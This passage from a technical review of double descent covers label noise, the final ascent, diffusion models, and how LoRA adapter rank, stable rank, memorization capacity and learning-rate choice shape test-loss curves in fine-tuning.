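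The gap was widest when the labels were entirely random. The best possible prediction then assigns each class a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.303 nats. At width 14, near the peak, the ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 nats, while the averaged predictions had a loss of 2.303.

The methods in this comparison differ in more than averaging, because the noisier one also discourages large weights and need not fit the training labels exactly. Cheng and Spiegel also averaged networks trained in the ordinary way. With 20% noise, averaging 32 or more networks removed the rise in wrong answers between widths 8 and 10. With random labels, test loss still rose between widths 10 and 14 after averaging 16 networks. Much of the peak therefore comes from relying on a single fit, but averaging a modest number of ordinary networks does not always remove it.

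### How far the second descent goes

A practitioner choosing a model size also needs to know whether the largest model outperforms the best small one. Ma ran width sweeps on two architectures with 20% label noise and three random seeds per width. The last column of the table gives the loss of a model that assigns every class the same probability. Losses are in nats, and widths are in brackets.

| Network and training set | Pre-peak minimum | Peak | Largest width | Equal probabilities |
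|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 5,000 CIFAR-100 images | 6.43 (2) | 9.34 (4) | 5.77 (16) | 4.61 |
| ResNet-18, 12,500 CIFAR-10 images | 2.56 (2) | 5.30 (4) | 2.36 (32) | 2.30 |
| Vision transformer, 5,000 CIFAR-100 images | 4.21 (24) | 7.44 (96) | 6.88 (384) | 4.61 |

The ResNets completed the second descent. In every seed and on both datasets, the widest ResNet had a lower test loss than any ResNet before the peak. The vision transformer, which applies the transformer architecture to patches of an image, did not. Its test loss rose by 3.23 nats to the peak and then fell by only 0.56. It trained on the same CIFAR-100 images and wrong labels as the ResNets, and Ma concludes that the architecture determines whether the descent is complete.

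The last column complicates that conclusion. Even the widest ResNets had a higher loss than a model that assigns equal probabilities, because they made many confident mistakes. On CIFAR-100, this was already true of the narrowest ResNet, at 6.43 nats, so the sweep may have started after the loss had begun rising towards its peak. The narrowest vision transformer fitted only 39.5% of its training labels, and its loss was below the 4.61 nats that equal probabilities would give. The wider ResNets therefore had a higher starting loss to improve on, and some of the contrast between the architectures may come from where each sweep began.

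The vision transformer's accuracy also behaved differently from its loss. The share of correct answers fell from 12.5% at width 24 to 9.8% at width 48, then returned to 12.3% at width 192. The second descent in error rate was therefore nearly complete, but the wide networks were far more confident when wrong than the narrowest one. This fits the theory of cross-entropy loss, which suggested a second descent in the error rate and a much weaker one in the loss.

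### Two test losses for one diffusion model

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, show more clearly how the choice of test loss matters. During training, a developer adds random noise to real images and the network learns to predict that noise. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces. They gave each of $n$ images $m$ fixed patterns of noise, so each network had $nm$ noisy images to fit.

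The loss on new images with new noise fell, peaked and fell again, but this second descent levelled off above the earlier minimum. The loss on the training images with new noise kept falling, to very small values in the largest networks. By this loss, the largest networks seemed the best, but they had come close to memorizing the training photographs.

Unlike in ordinary regression, bias rose and stayed high, although variance still fell after the peak. Urfin and colleagues explain that training favours a solution that removes noise by moving noisy images toward the training images. Among all the ways to fit the data, a large network finds one that does this well but generates new faces poorly. In their linear theory, the second descent ends below the earlier minimum when each image has one pattern of noise, but the harm from overfitting is already visible with two.

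The peak came at roughly $nmd$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of pixels. For 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels and eight noise patterns each, that is about 17 million parameters. Developers normally draw fresh noise on every pass, which can mean some 2,000 patterns per image. The peak would then lie at sizes far beyond those in use, and developers would see only the rise in test loss before it. Stopping each run at its lowest test loss removed the peak, and larger networks then did better throughout.

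### The final ascent

In the experiments above, a large model's disadvantage was a second descent that ended too early. In the final ascent, test loss turns upward again at the largest widths. Xue and colleagues analysed it in a network with $d$ inputs and $p$ hidden units whose first layer stays random, trained with a ridge penalty. When there are many more examples than inputs, wrong labels add the following amount to the test loss:

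$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,(a-b)\left(1-\frac{\lambda_0}{b}\right), \qquad a = 1+\gamma+\lambda_0, \qquad b = \sqrt{a^2-4\gamma}.$$

Here $\gamma = p/d$ is the relative width, $\lambda_0$ is the strength of the penalty after scaling for the number of examples, and $\kappa$ is the noise variance divided by $n/d$. Doubling the number of examples halves $\kappa$ and so halves the whole expression.

Without a penalty, the expression reduces to $\kappa$ times the smaller of $\gamma$ and 1, so it stops growing once there are as many hidden units as inputs. With $\lambda_0 = 0.2$, it is $0.50\kappa$ at $\gamma=1$, $0.74\kappa$ at $\gamma=2$ and $0.96\kappa$ at $\gamma=10$. The penalty reduces the effect of wrong labels on networks of moderate width, but it helps less as they widen, because a wider network can make the same predictions with smaller weights. This is why stronger regularization makes the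 final ascent easier to see. It also suggests that a penalty tuned for each width might remove the ascent, consistent with the proof by Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues that a larger linear model with its own best penalty does no worse.

This theory assumes far more examples than hidden units, so the network never reaches an interpolation threshold. The researchers therefore simulated training with fewer examples, and the final ascent still appeared unless both the penalty and the number of examples per input were small.

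Experiments with ordinary networks largely followed the theory:

- On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the test loss showed double descent with a weight penalty of 0.0005 and a final ascent with 0.001.
- With 60% wrong labels, the final ascent appeared when the researchers used a twentieth of CIFAR-10, but not when they used a fifth.
- Errors that depend on the class, as human errors tend to, were more harmful than uniformly random ones. With the full CIFAR-10 training set and the smaller penalty, 30% was enough.
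- A training method designed to resist wrong labels brought on the final ascent at 40% noise with the full training set. Without it, the ascent was absent even at 60% noise with a fifth of the data.

Xue and colleagues also kept the width fixed and removed a share of the trainable weights at random. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, removing an intermediate share gave the lowest test loss, and the best networks overall were wide ones with few trainable weights. Training fewer weights can therefore help with noisy labels even when the network is large.

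Poor training can produce a similar rise. In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026), the test error of a network with one hidden layer rose again at large widths. Retraining with a learning rate of 0.01 for 4,000 passes lowered the error and restored double descent. Ma attributes the late rise in Ma's vision transformer to the final ascent, but it is weak evidence for either cause. Test loss rose by only 0.07 nats, from 6.81 at width 192 to 6.88 at width 384, while results at a single width varied by about 0.05 between seeds.

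### Does double descent matter in practice?

Jeffares and van der Schaar class double descent as an edge case, a surprising effect that rarely troubles anyone building real systems, partly because it is absent from scaling studies of language models and vision transformers. Such studies usually describe test loss with a formula like the one that Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, take as their starting point:

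$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of data and the other symbols are positive constants. For any amount of data, this loss falls as the model grows. The formula has no room for a peak, and its good fit to many training runs is evidence that no large peak occurs in the range they cover. Huang and colleagues trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and found that only the larger ones learned rare and complex tasks. The extra capacity was still going into real structure in the data.

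The 2019 experiments mostly support the explanation that regularization prevents the peak, since stopping each run at its best point usually removed the peak. The exception was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, which still peaked. Milder regularization was less effective at preventing the peak. The translation models peaked even though they were trained with label smoothing, which discourages a model from putting all its probability on one token.

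Another explanation is the amount of data. Developers usually train on most pretraining text only once or a few times, so a model has little opportunity to memorize it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) compares the information in a training set with the amount a language model can store. Test loss rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the set exceeded it, at roughly 100,000 samples depending on the model's size. Double descent therefore does occur in language models if the dataset is small enough, but pretraining sets are so large that the models stay well below their interpolation threshold, where extra capacity helps.

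This explanation does not apply to fine-tuning on a small dataset. Regularization might still apply, because anyone with a clean validation set can stop early. The objection is therefore strongest when double descent is treated as a problem in pretraining, and weaker when someone fine-tunes to completion on a small, noisy dataset.

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that explaining double descent for its own sake has little value, but that researchers should keep studying it because it is a good test for broader theories of how networks learn. They credit it with prompting new work on memorization, benign overfitting and the bias–variance trade-off, and with leading to new measures of model complexity and a practical method for setting different learning rates in different layers.

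## What capacity means for an adapter

In the experiments on networks trained from scratch, researchers raised capacity by making the whole network wider. Someone who fine-tunes with LoRA raises the rank instead. Rank is only one of several quantities that "capacity" could mean for an adapter:

- The nominal rank is the number $r$ that the user chooses.
- The trainable-weight count is how many numbers training can change, including any new output layer.
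- The stable rank of the learned correction measures how many directions the correction really uses after training.
- The measured fit is the share of training labels, wrong ones included, that the adapted model reproduces after a given amount of training.

A curve of test loss can look quite different depending on which of these is on the horizontal axis.

### The peak depends on what the axis counts

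Belkin and colleagues found double descent in decision trees and linear regression as well as in neural networks. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) repeated the experiments that did not use neural networks. They argue that each curve combines two ways of adding parameters, and the second descent starts where the curve switches from one to the other.

Decision trees show most clearly that the double descent peak can depend on how capacity is increased. A decision tree sorts examples into groups called leaves and predicts the average answer in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues added leaves to a single tree until it could use no more, then added parameters by averaging more and more full-grown trees. Test error peaked where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. When Curth and colleagues varied leaves and trees separately, neither produced double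 descent. Adding leaves gave an error curve that was U-shaped or levelled off, and adding trees only lowered the error. Switching from leaves to trees earlier moved the peak or removed it.

In linear regression the switch is harder to see. With more features than training examples, the minimum-norm fit makes the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step compresses the features into $n$ combinations, one per training example, without using the answers. The second runs ordinary least squares on those combinations. Once the number of features $p$ exceeds $n$, the number of fitted coefficients stays at $n$ and extra features only improve the combinations. Curth and colleagues controlled the two steps separately, which let them move the peak away from $p=n$ and produce several peaks.

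They then looked for a single measure of complexity that would suit all these models. Each model predicts a weighted sum of the training answers, $\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. For a set of $m$ inputs, they define the effective number of parameters as

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_j)^2 .$$

A model that copies the answer of the nearest training example has $n$ effective parameters, while one that averages the nearest $k$ answers has $n/k$. A regression that fits its data exactly has $n$ effective parameters on its training inputs, because it returns each example's answer. On new inputs, the number of effective parameters can fall as the model grows. The test errors formed ordinary U-shaped curves when plotted against the number of effective parameters on new inputs.

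In the Gaussian model with 100 examples, the effective number of parameters on new inputs is about 102 with 50 features, 1,000 with 90, 101 with 200 and 11 with 1,000, so the largest model is the simplest by this measure. These values are 100 times the errors from noise calculated earlier, because the variance of the prediction is the sum of squared weights multiplied by the noise variance. The measure is therefore close to a restatement of the variance spike, and anyone using it has to train the model first. It still shows that a raw parameter count can be misleading.

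Curth and colleagues left neural networks as an open question. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends their measure, the effective number of parameters, to networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell cats from dogs, by adding up a linear approximation of every training step. Past the interpolation threshold, this number kept rising when measured on training images but fell when measured on new ones. The calculation covers squared loss with a single output, and it probably requires too much computation for very large networks.

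Researchers also disagree about which measure should replace the parameter count. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* uses effective dimensionality, which reflects how many parameters the data strongly determine, and argues that this measure decreases after the interpolation threshold, even in linear models. Curth and colleagues object that a measure of this kind, based on the curvature of the training loss, does not decrease in linear regression once there are more features than examples.

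### Parity and full rank

The effect of raising an adapter's rank also depends on whether it has reached full rank. For a matrix with $p$ rows and $d$ columns, full rank is the smaller of $p$ and $d$, because the matrix cannot have more independent directions than that. Up to full rank, raising the rank lets $BA$ equal corrections it could not equal before. At full rank, $BA$ can equal any correction, so raising the rank further only adds new ways to write the same ones.

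Parity is the rank at which the adapter has as many weights as the matrix. The adapter has $r(p+d)$ weights and the matrix has $pd$, so

$$r_{\text{parity}} = \frac{pd}{p+d}, \qquad r_{\text{full}} = \min(p,d).$$

An adapter has as many weights as the matrix it corrects when its rank is $\max(p,d)/(p+d)$ times full rank. This factor is at least a half and always below 1, so an adapter stops saving weights before it can express every correction.

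The main experiment in Ma uses DeiT-Tiny, a small pretrained vision transformer that represents each image patch with 192 numbers. In each attention layer, three matrices turn these numbers into a query, a key and a value, which control how information moves between patches. DeiT-Tiny stores the three as one matrix with 576 rows and 192 columns. The adapter reaches parity, with as many weights as this matrix, at rank $576 \times 192/768 = 144$. At full rank, which is 192, it has a third more weights than the matrix.

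Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, has separate matrices of different sizes:

| Matrix in each block | Rows × columns | Adapter weights | Parity | Full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 3,584 × 3,584 | 7,168$r$ | 1,792 | 3,584 |
| Key | 512 × 3,584 | 4,096$r$ | 448 | 512 |
| Value | 512 × 3,584 | 4,096$r$ | 448 | 512 |
| All three | 16,515,072 weights | 15,360$r$ | about 1,075 | 3,584 |

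At rank 1,075, the adapters on the key and value matrices each have 2.4 times as many weights as the matrix they adapt. The query adapter has only 60% as many weights as its matrix and is far from full rank. Two language models whose adapters have the same nominal rank, or even the same ratio of adapter weights to dense weights, can therefore differ in which corrections their adapters can express.

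### A ceiling on the labels an adapter can fit

An adapter's weight count overstates its freedom. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$, replacing $B$ with $BM$ and $A$ with $M^{-1}A$ leaves the product unchanged. That makes $r^2$ of the weights redundant. A rank-$r$ correction to a $d \times k$ matrix has

$$r(d+k) - r^2 = r(d+k-r)$$

degrees of freedom, the number of values that can vary independently. For the fused matrix in DeiT-Tiny, an adapter at parity has 110,592 weights but only 89,856 degrees of freedom.

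*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) uses this count to limit what an adapter can memorize. Each training example places at least one condition on the correction. With more than $r(d+k-r)$ examples, the correction cannot meet every possible set of conditions, so there are some labellings of the examples that the adapter cannot fit.

This bound is an upper limit and does not predict where fitting occurs. An adapter cannot fit every possible labeling above the limit, but it may still fit a real dataset whose labels follow a pattern that a small correction can reproduce. Staying below the limit does not guarantee a fit, which also depends on the inputs and the training procedure. Steele adds that the bound is only a qualitative guide for classification, which does not require outputs to match exactly.

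Steele also trained adapters of ranks 2 to 64 to sort news articles from the AG News dataset into four topics. With correct labels, every rank exceeded 99% training accuracy. When many labels were wrong, ranks 2 and 4 stayed below 100%, while ranks 32 and 64 came close to 100% even with 40% of the labels wrong. This confirms that fitting noise takes more rank than fitting a pattern, but it is weak evidence for the formula, since any measure that grows with rank would predict the same ordering.

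### Where fitting begins

Ma measured the fit directly by training DeiT-Tiny for 40 passes over 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, 20% of which had wrong labels. The training updated a new output layer and adapters on the attention matrices of the last six blocks. At rank 0, it updated only the output layer.

| Rank | Trainable weights | Weights per example | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19,300 | 3.9 | 66.5% |
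| 1 | 23,908 | 4.8 | 74.6% |
| 8 | 56,164 | 11 | 88.7% |
| 16 | 93,028 | 19 | 98.0% |
| 24 | 129,892 | 26 | 99.9% |
| 64 | 314,212 | 63 | 100% |

Three events that coincide at $p=n$ in plain linear regression happen at different ranks here. The weights already outnumber the 5,000 examples at rank 0, training accuracy first reaches 99% at rank 24, and test loss peaks at rank 64. The peak is broad, with ranks 80 and 96 giving almost the same loss.

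The weight count is not very informative because the output layer's 19,300 weights all act on the same 192 frozen features, with a separate set of 193 weights for each of the 100 classes. A fairer comparison with linear regression uses 192 features against 5,000 examples. The ceiling from Steele does not help either. Even at rank 1, the six corrections and the output layer have about 23,900 degrees of freedom in total, so a simple count does not rule out fitting every training label, yet the model missed a quarter of them.

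These results support Curth and colleagues' general point about raw parameter counts. Their specific explanation, that the second descent begins where extra parameters take on a new role, fits less well. That change would most naturally come at full rank, but test loss starts falling at about a third of full rank. Some other change may happen near rank 64, but finding it would require a measure such as the effective number of parameters on new inputs, which Ma did not calculate.

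The rank needed to fit the labels also varies widely between models. Swin-Tiny, another vision transformer, reached 99.2% training accuracy at rank 1, with about 12,000 adapter weights. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reached 98.8% at rank 512 on 5,000 noisy AG News articles and passed 99% at its full rank of 768, with about 14 million adapter weights. GPT-2 trained for 12 passes and Swin-Tiny for 40, so training time may explain part of this gap. On similar news data, Qwen2.5-7B fitted 89.8% of its labels at rank 8 and all of them at rank 64 after 20 passes.

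A threshold measured this way depends on the training procedure as well as the model, as does the effective model complexity of Nakkiran and colleagues. Doubling DeiT-Tiny's training from 40 to 80 passes moved its peak from rank 64 to rank 32.

Training loss can also predict test loss better than rank does. Ma compared 175 runs of DeiT-Tiny that differed in rank, training length, learning rate and scaling factor. Test loss had a Spearman correlation (which compares orderings) of $-0.86$ with training loss and 0.40 with nominal rank. The runs that fitted their noisy labels most closely tended to do worst on new images. Adjusting for training length weakened the correlations to $-0.55$ and 0.31. In a broader set of 486 runs, which also varied the amount of data and other settings, the correlations were $-0.43$ and 0.37, so training loss was only slightly better than rank as a predictor.

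### How much an adapter can store

Training accuracy depends on both how much an adapter can store and how easy the labels are to learn. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, separated the two by training adapters on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 704 bits of information. If the trained model could encode a sequence in 200 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 504.

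On a small language model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per weight and LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4. Capacity also depended on where the adapter was placed, even at the same size. With about 37,000 weights, an adapter on the attention layers stored 2.03 bits per weight, while one on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored 3.06. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a smaller relative of Qwen2.5-7B, with 0.53 bits per weight for attention and 2.27 for feed-forward.

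The frozen model can also limit how much an adapter stores, and the adapter's weight count does not reflect this limit. On a network with random weights, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per weight, because the network's outputs were too small to express confident predictions. When Tan and colleagues let training adjust a single number that multiplied all the outputs, storage rose to 3.23 bits per weight.

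Storage per weight also changes with rank. Tan and colleagues found that it rose from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16, so total storage grew slightly faster than the number of weights. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ranks from 2 to 1,024 on two models with about 8 billion parameters, using invented phone numbers and false facts. Higher-rank adapters memorized more in total, but the amount per weight peaked at a low rank and then declined. The two results are compatible if storage per weight rises over the lowest ranks and falls later. The studies also used different tasks and training budgets, which matters because Tan and colleagues measured 14% to 34% less storage after 16,000 steps than after 256,000.

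An adapter's storage capacity in bits is another limit that training may not reach. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, recording which of the 5,000 labels were wrong, and what they were changed to, takes about 5,200 bits. The rank-1 adapter had 92,160 weights. Even at the 0.53 bits per weight measured on the smaller model, it could hold about 49,000 bits. Yet its training accuracy was 80.7%, close to the share of labels that were correct. If the estimate carries over to this model, the adapter had ample room for the wrong labels, but the training procedure did not make it memorize them.

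### How many directions a correction uses

The stable rank describes the correction that training actually produced. For a correction $\Delta W$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, it is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

A matrix with ten equal, nonzero singular values has a stable rank of 10. If one singular value is 10 and the other nine are 1, the stable rank is only 1.09, although the matrix still has rank 10.

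Ma found that the stable rank grows much more slowly than the nominal rank. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Nominal rank | 1 | 8 | 64 | 448 | 1,075 | 3,584 | Dense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 15.0 |

The full-rank adapter could have produced the same correction as dense fine-tuning, but the correction it learned was concentrated in far fewer directions. The gap was smaller for DeiT-Tiny, where the full-rank adapter's correction had a stable rank of 11.2, compared with 29.2 for dense fine-tuning.

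Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping found the same slow growth in two sizes of RoBERTa, an older language model, on three language-understanding tasks (*Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*). They chose the best learning rate for each configuration, so a learning rate that suits only some ranks probably doesn't fully explain the slow growth.

Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Batra describe a possible mechanism in *Spectral Dynamics of Low-Rank Adaptation*. In their idealized model of training, the correction moves toward a target, and its strongest directions grow first. If the adapter has more rank than the target needs, the surplus singular values shrink to zero, and they conclude that surplus rank is harmless. That conclusion is doubtful when some labels are wrong, because the best fit to the training set may include directions that only memorize those labels.

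Weaker directions may still contribute to the fit when stable rank is low. When the adapter's rank increased from 8 to 64, the stable rank of the Qwen correction rose only from 1.3 to 1.5, while training accuracy rose from 89.8% to 100%. Weak directions may have been responsible for much of the memorization, although the larger adapter may also have trained faster at the shared learning rate. Stable rank also does not determine how well a model predicts. When Ma added a penalty that raised the stable rank of a DeiT-Tiny adapter above that of dense fine-tuning, test loss improved only slightly.

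### A rank threshold for training loss

Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, ask how much rank an adapter needs to reach the best possible training loss. They start from the fact that a correction $T$ to a layer's weights affects training predictions only through the product $TH$, where the columns of $H$ are the layer's inputs, so two corrections with the same product give identical training predictions. Among such equivalent corrections, a penalty on large weights can favour one of low rank.

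The bottleneck rank, $b$, is the number of independent values in $TH$ that a correction can change. For one frozen layer, the penalized training problem provably has a best solution whose rank $r$ satisfies $r(r+1)/2 \le b$. This limit can be loose. For the fused matrix in DeiT-Tiny, $b$ can be as high as 110,592, which allows ranks up to 469, well above the matrix's full rank of 192.

The limits are tighter for attention. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues tested them on Qwen2.5-1.5B with three language-understanding tasks, adapting the query matrix of a single attention head in two layers. Below the estimated threshold, training loss was clearly higher. At or above it, the loss curves nearly overlapped and approached the loss of full fine-tuning. With many training examples, the estimated threshold was 128, the full rank of that query matrix, so a match is unsurprising. The case with few examples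 is more informative because the estimated threshold was lower.

The theorem shows that a low-rank solution exists, but not that training will find it. The threshold also differs from the interpolation threshold, because full fine-tuning of a small part of a model may leave many training labels unfitted. A matching training loss also doesn't imply a matching test loss. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, dense fine-tuning and every adapter Ma tested from rank 64 upward fitted all the training labels, but their test losses differed.

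## Loss curves that resemble double descent but have other causes

To show double descent in adapter rank, an experimenter has to plot the test loss at the end of training against rank. Researchers have also used the term for curves of training loss and for curves that track a single adapter during training. Some of these curves have little to do with capacity, so they are a poor guide to choosing a rank.

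### A jump in training loss

In *LoRA-MGPO*, Chang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to fix what they call double descent in LoRA. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics problems, the training loss fell, jumped temporarily and then settled. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the jump grew as they raised the LoRA rank from 16 to 128, and it could be even larger with full fine-tuning.

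In these runs the fit to the training data got worse for a time, whereas in double descent it keeps improving while test loss rises. The extra capacity of a higher rank cannot explain this, because a higher-rank adapter can represent any update that a lower-rank one can. More likely, the optimizer took steps that were too large. Memorization is also unlikely, because the comparison across ranks covers about 3,000 steps, which is roughly one pass over the data if these runs used the same 100,000 examples and batch size of 32 as the paper's benchmark runs.

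The first version of *LoRA-GGPO* (Chang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows test loss over the training of a single rank-8 adapter for LLaMA-3.2-3B on WikiQA, a set of questions with candidate answers. According to the text, test loss rose, fell and rose again, which is the reverse of double descent. Chang and colleagues thought the low rank caused this by limiting what the model could express, but that explanation does not fit their later finding that the jump grew with rank. Neither version plots final test loss against rank.

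Their remedy builds on sharpness-aware minimization, a method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. The original method computes two gradients per step, one to find a harmful shift and one to update the weights. Chang and colleagues save the first computation by reusing the optimizer's momentum $m$, a running average of past gradients. They shift the adapter's weights by

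$$\varepsilon = \rho\,\frac{m}{\lVert m\rVert\,\bar g},$$

where $\rho$ is a constant and $\bar g$ is a running average of the gradient's size. They then compute the gradient at the shifted weights and apply it to the original ones. Large gradients make the shift smaller, which is meant to keep it from destabilizing training. In their plots, the method removed the jump at every rank. It took about 18% more training time than ordinary LoRA.

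At rank 8, the method reached 54.6% accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, compared with 42.1% for ordinary LoRA and 59.4% for full fine-tuning. With a smaller model, it raised the average score on five language-understanding tasks from 82.1 to 88.8.

These gains are weak evidence that the jump was harmful. The GSM8K runs used a learning rate of 0.00002, 1/25 of the rate used in the rank comparison, and the paper does not show that ordinary LoRA had a jump at that setting. The baseline may have learned too slowly. LoRA+, a variant that raises the learning rate of $B$ sixteenfold, reached 52.1% in the same comparison, closing most of the gap between ordinary LoRA and the new method.

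Accuracy also did not fall as rank increased. With the remedy, it rose from 54.6% at rank 8 to 55.7% at rank 32 and 57.0% at rank 128. LoRA-GA, a variant that initializes the adapter differently and does not use the remedy, scored 53.6%, 55.1% and 55.1% at the same ranks. The paper gives no scores for ordinary LoRA at the two higher ranks. Three ranks, all far below full rank, could not show a complete double descent curve.

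### Learning rates that suit only some ranks

The jump may come from using one learning rate at every rank. Chen and colleagues worked out how the best rate depends on rank by estimating how much one training step changes a layer's output. They replaced Adam with a simpler optimizer that moves every weight up or down by exactly the learning rate $\eta$.

Suppose the layer has $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, $B$ starts at zero, and $c$ is the factor that multiplies $BA$, written $\alpha/r$ in the usual form of LoRA. After a few steps:

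1. Each entry of $B$ has a size of about $\eta$.
2. The $n$ weights in each row of $A$ have moved by about $\eta$ in directions that reinforce one another, so each of the $r$ numbers in $Ax$ has changed by about $\eta n$.
3. Multiplying by $B$ adds up $r$ products of size $\eta \times \eta n$, so the output changes by about $c\,r\,n\,\eta^2$ per step.

If this change is too small, the adapter learns slowly, and if it is too large, training becomes unstable. Keeping it the same at every rank requires

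$$\eta \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{c\,r\,n}}.$$

When $c$ is constant, this gives the familiar $1/\sqrt r$ rule. When $c$ is proportional to $1/r$, the rank cancels out, so the same rate should work for every adapter. When $c$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt r$, the best rate shrinks only as $r^{-1/4}$.

The sweeps by Chen and colleagues on language and vision models mostly agreed with these rules. When $c$ was 1, the best learning rate fell as the rank grew, although neighbouring ranks sometimes had the same best value because each rate they tried was double the one before. For two of the language models, doubling the best rate could greatly worsen the final training loss or make training diverge.

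In their rank comparison, Chang and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to $r$, so $c$ is 1 at every rank. By the formula, going from rank 16 to rank 128 at a fixed learning rate makes each step's effect on the output eight times as large. The best rate should fall by a factor of $\sqrt 8$, or about 2.8, so a rate that suited rank 16 would be much too high for rank 128.

This explanation of the jump is an inference that neither group tested. The theory concerns the best learning rate and does not predict temporary jumps. But two other observations are consistent with the explanation. At rank 128, the training loss oscillated more when Chang and colleagues raised the learning rate. Full fine-tuning, which had the larger jump, usually needs a smaller learning rate than LoRA, one tenth as large by a rule of thumb that Chen and colleagues mention.

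One extra run, with a rank-128 adapter trained at a learning rate of 0.00025, would test the inference, because it has the same value of $r\eta^2$ as a rank-32 adapter trained at 0.0005. If the learning rate causes the jump, the two training curves should look similar. If the jump is still far larger at rank 128, something else is responsible.

The effect of a poorly chosen learning rate on final test loss is harder to predict. An unstable run may fit badly and end with a high test loss, which makes the high rank look harmful. With noisy labels, the bias can go the other way, because failing to fit the wrong labels may help an adapter on new data. Ma's runs with higher training loss tended to do better on new data. A rank sweep at a single learning rate can therefore create a false peak or hide a real one, so Ma also checked the learning rate at individual ranks.

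### Peaks that appear during training

Test loss can also fall, rise and fall again as one model trains. Researchers call this epoch-wise double descent, where an epoch is one pass over the training set. It is related to double descent with increasing model capacity, because longer training also raises effective model complexity, but a curve from one adapter cannot show how an adapter of another rank would perform.

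*Forget Me Not* (2025) links the peak in classifiers to wrong labels. Test accuracy dipped while the network memorized wrong labels, then recovered later in training, when most of the newly memorized examples had correct labels. The proposed explanation is that the network learns real but difficult patterns late, partly while it is also memorizing the useless details of mislabelled examples.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) separates the features a network computes from the final layer that turns them into an answer. To measure the features, the researchers trained a new linear classifier on them. This classifier was more accurate on clean labels than the network itself, so the network's final layer was making poor use of the features. The features also deteriorated while test accuracy was falling. Wrong labels came to dominate the updates to the final layer during the recovery. Both the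 peak and these warning signs disappeared when the researchers removed the label noise.

The two accounts of the recovery differ in emphasis, but both can be true. Most of the examples a network is newly memorizing can be correctly labelled, while a smaller number of wrongly labelled ones produce the largest updates.

Differences in learning speed within a model can contribute to this pattern, as can label noise. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) reviews earlier work in which each part of a model has its own U-shaped curve of test loss over time. If the fast-learning part begins to overfit before the slow-learning part has learned much, the sum of the two curves can fall, rise and fall again.

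Experimenters usually train every adapter in a rank sweep for the same number of steps. A larger adapter may fit its data sooner and so be further along its own loss curve when training stops. Differences between ranks would then partly reflect how far along its curve each adapter was. That may be why longer training moved the peak in Ma's sweep to a lower rank.

Test loss can also peak when a language model is trained on the same text many times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), several models trained on 100 million distinct tokens had a higher test loss after 200 passes, and the loss fell again with more passes. The researchers removed most of these runs before fitting their scaling formula, because the formula assumes that loss only falls with more passes. A smooth scaling law is therefore weaker evidence against double descent if it was fitted without the runs that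 peaked.

### Repeated data

Pretraining text often contains duplicates, and repeating a small part of the text can produce a peak in the loss curve even when the rest is new. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens appeared once and 10% were repeats from a smaller pool. They could repeat a large pool a few times or a small pool many times without changing the total number of tokens.

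The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions. A model with 800 million parameters that saw 0.1% of the data about 100 times did nearly as badly as a 340-million-parameter model trained without repeated data. The damage peaked where training loss on the repeated text approached zero, much like the peak at an interpolation threshold. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that at this point the model can only just memorize the repeated text and spends much of its capacity doing so.

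The shape of the test loss curve during training depended on how much of the data was repeated. When repeats made up 90% of the tokens, test loss could fall, rise and fall again within a single run. At 50%, the rise became a long plateau.

Average test loss also understated some of the harm. On ordinary text, models trained with 3% repeated data did no worse than models 15% smaller, but on a test of copying a repeated paragraph, they could do as badly as models a third their size.

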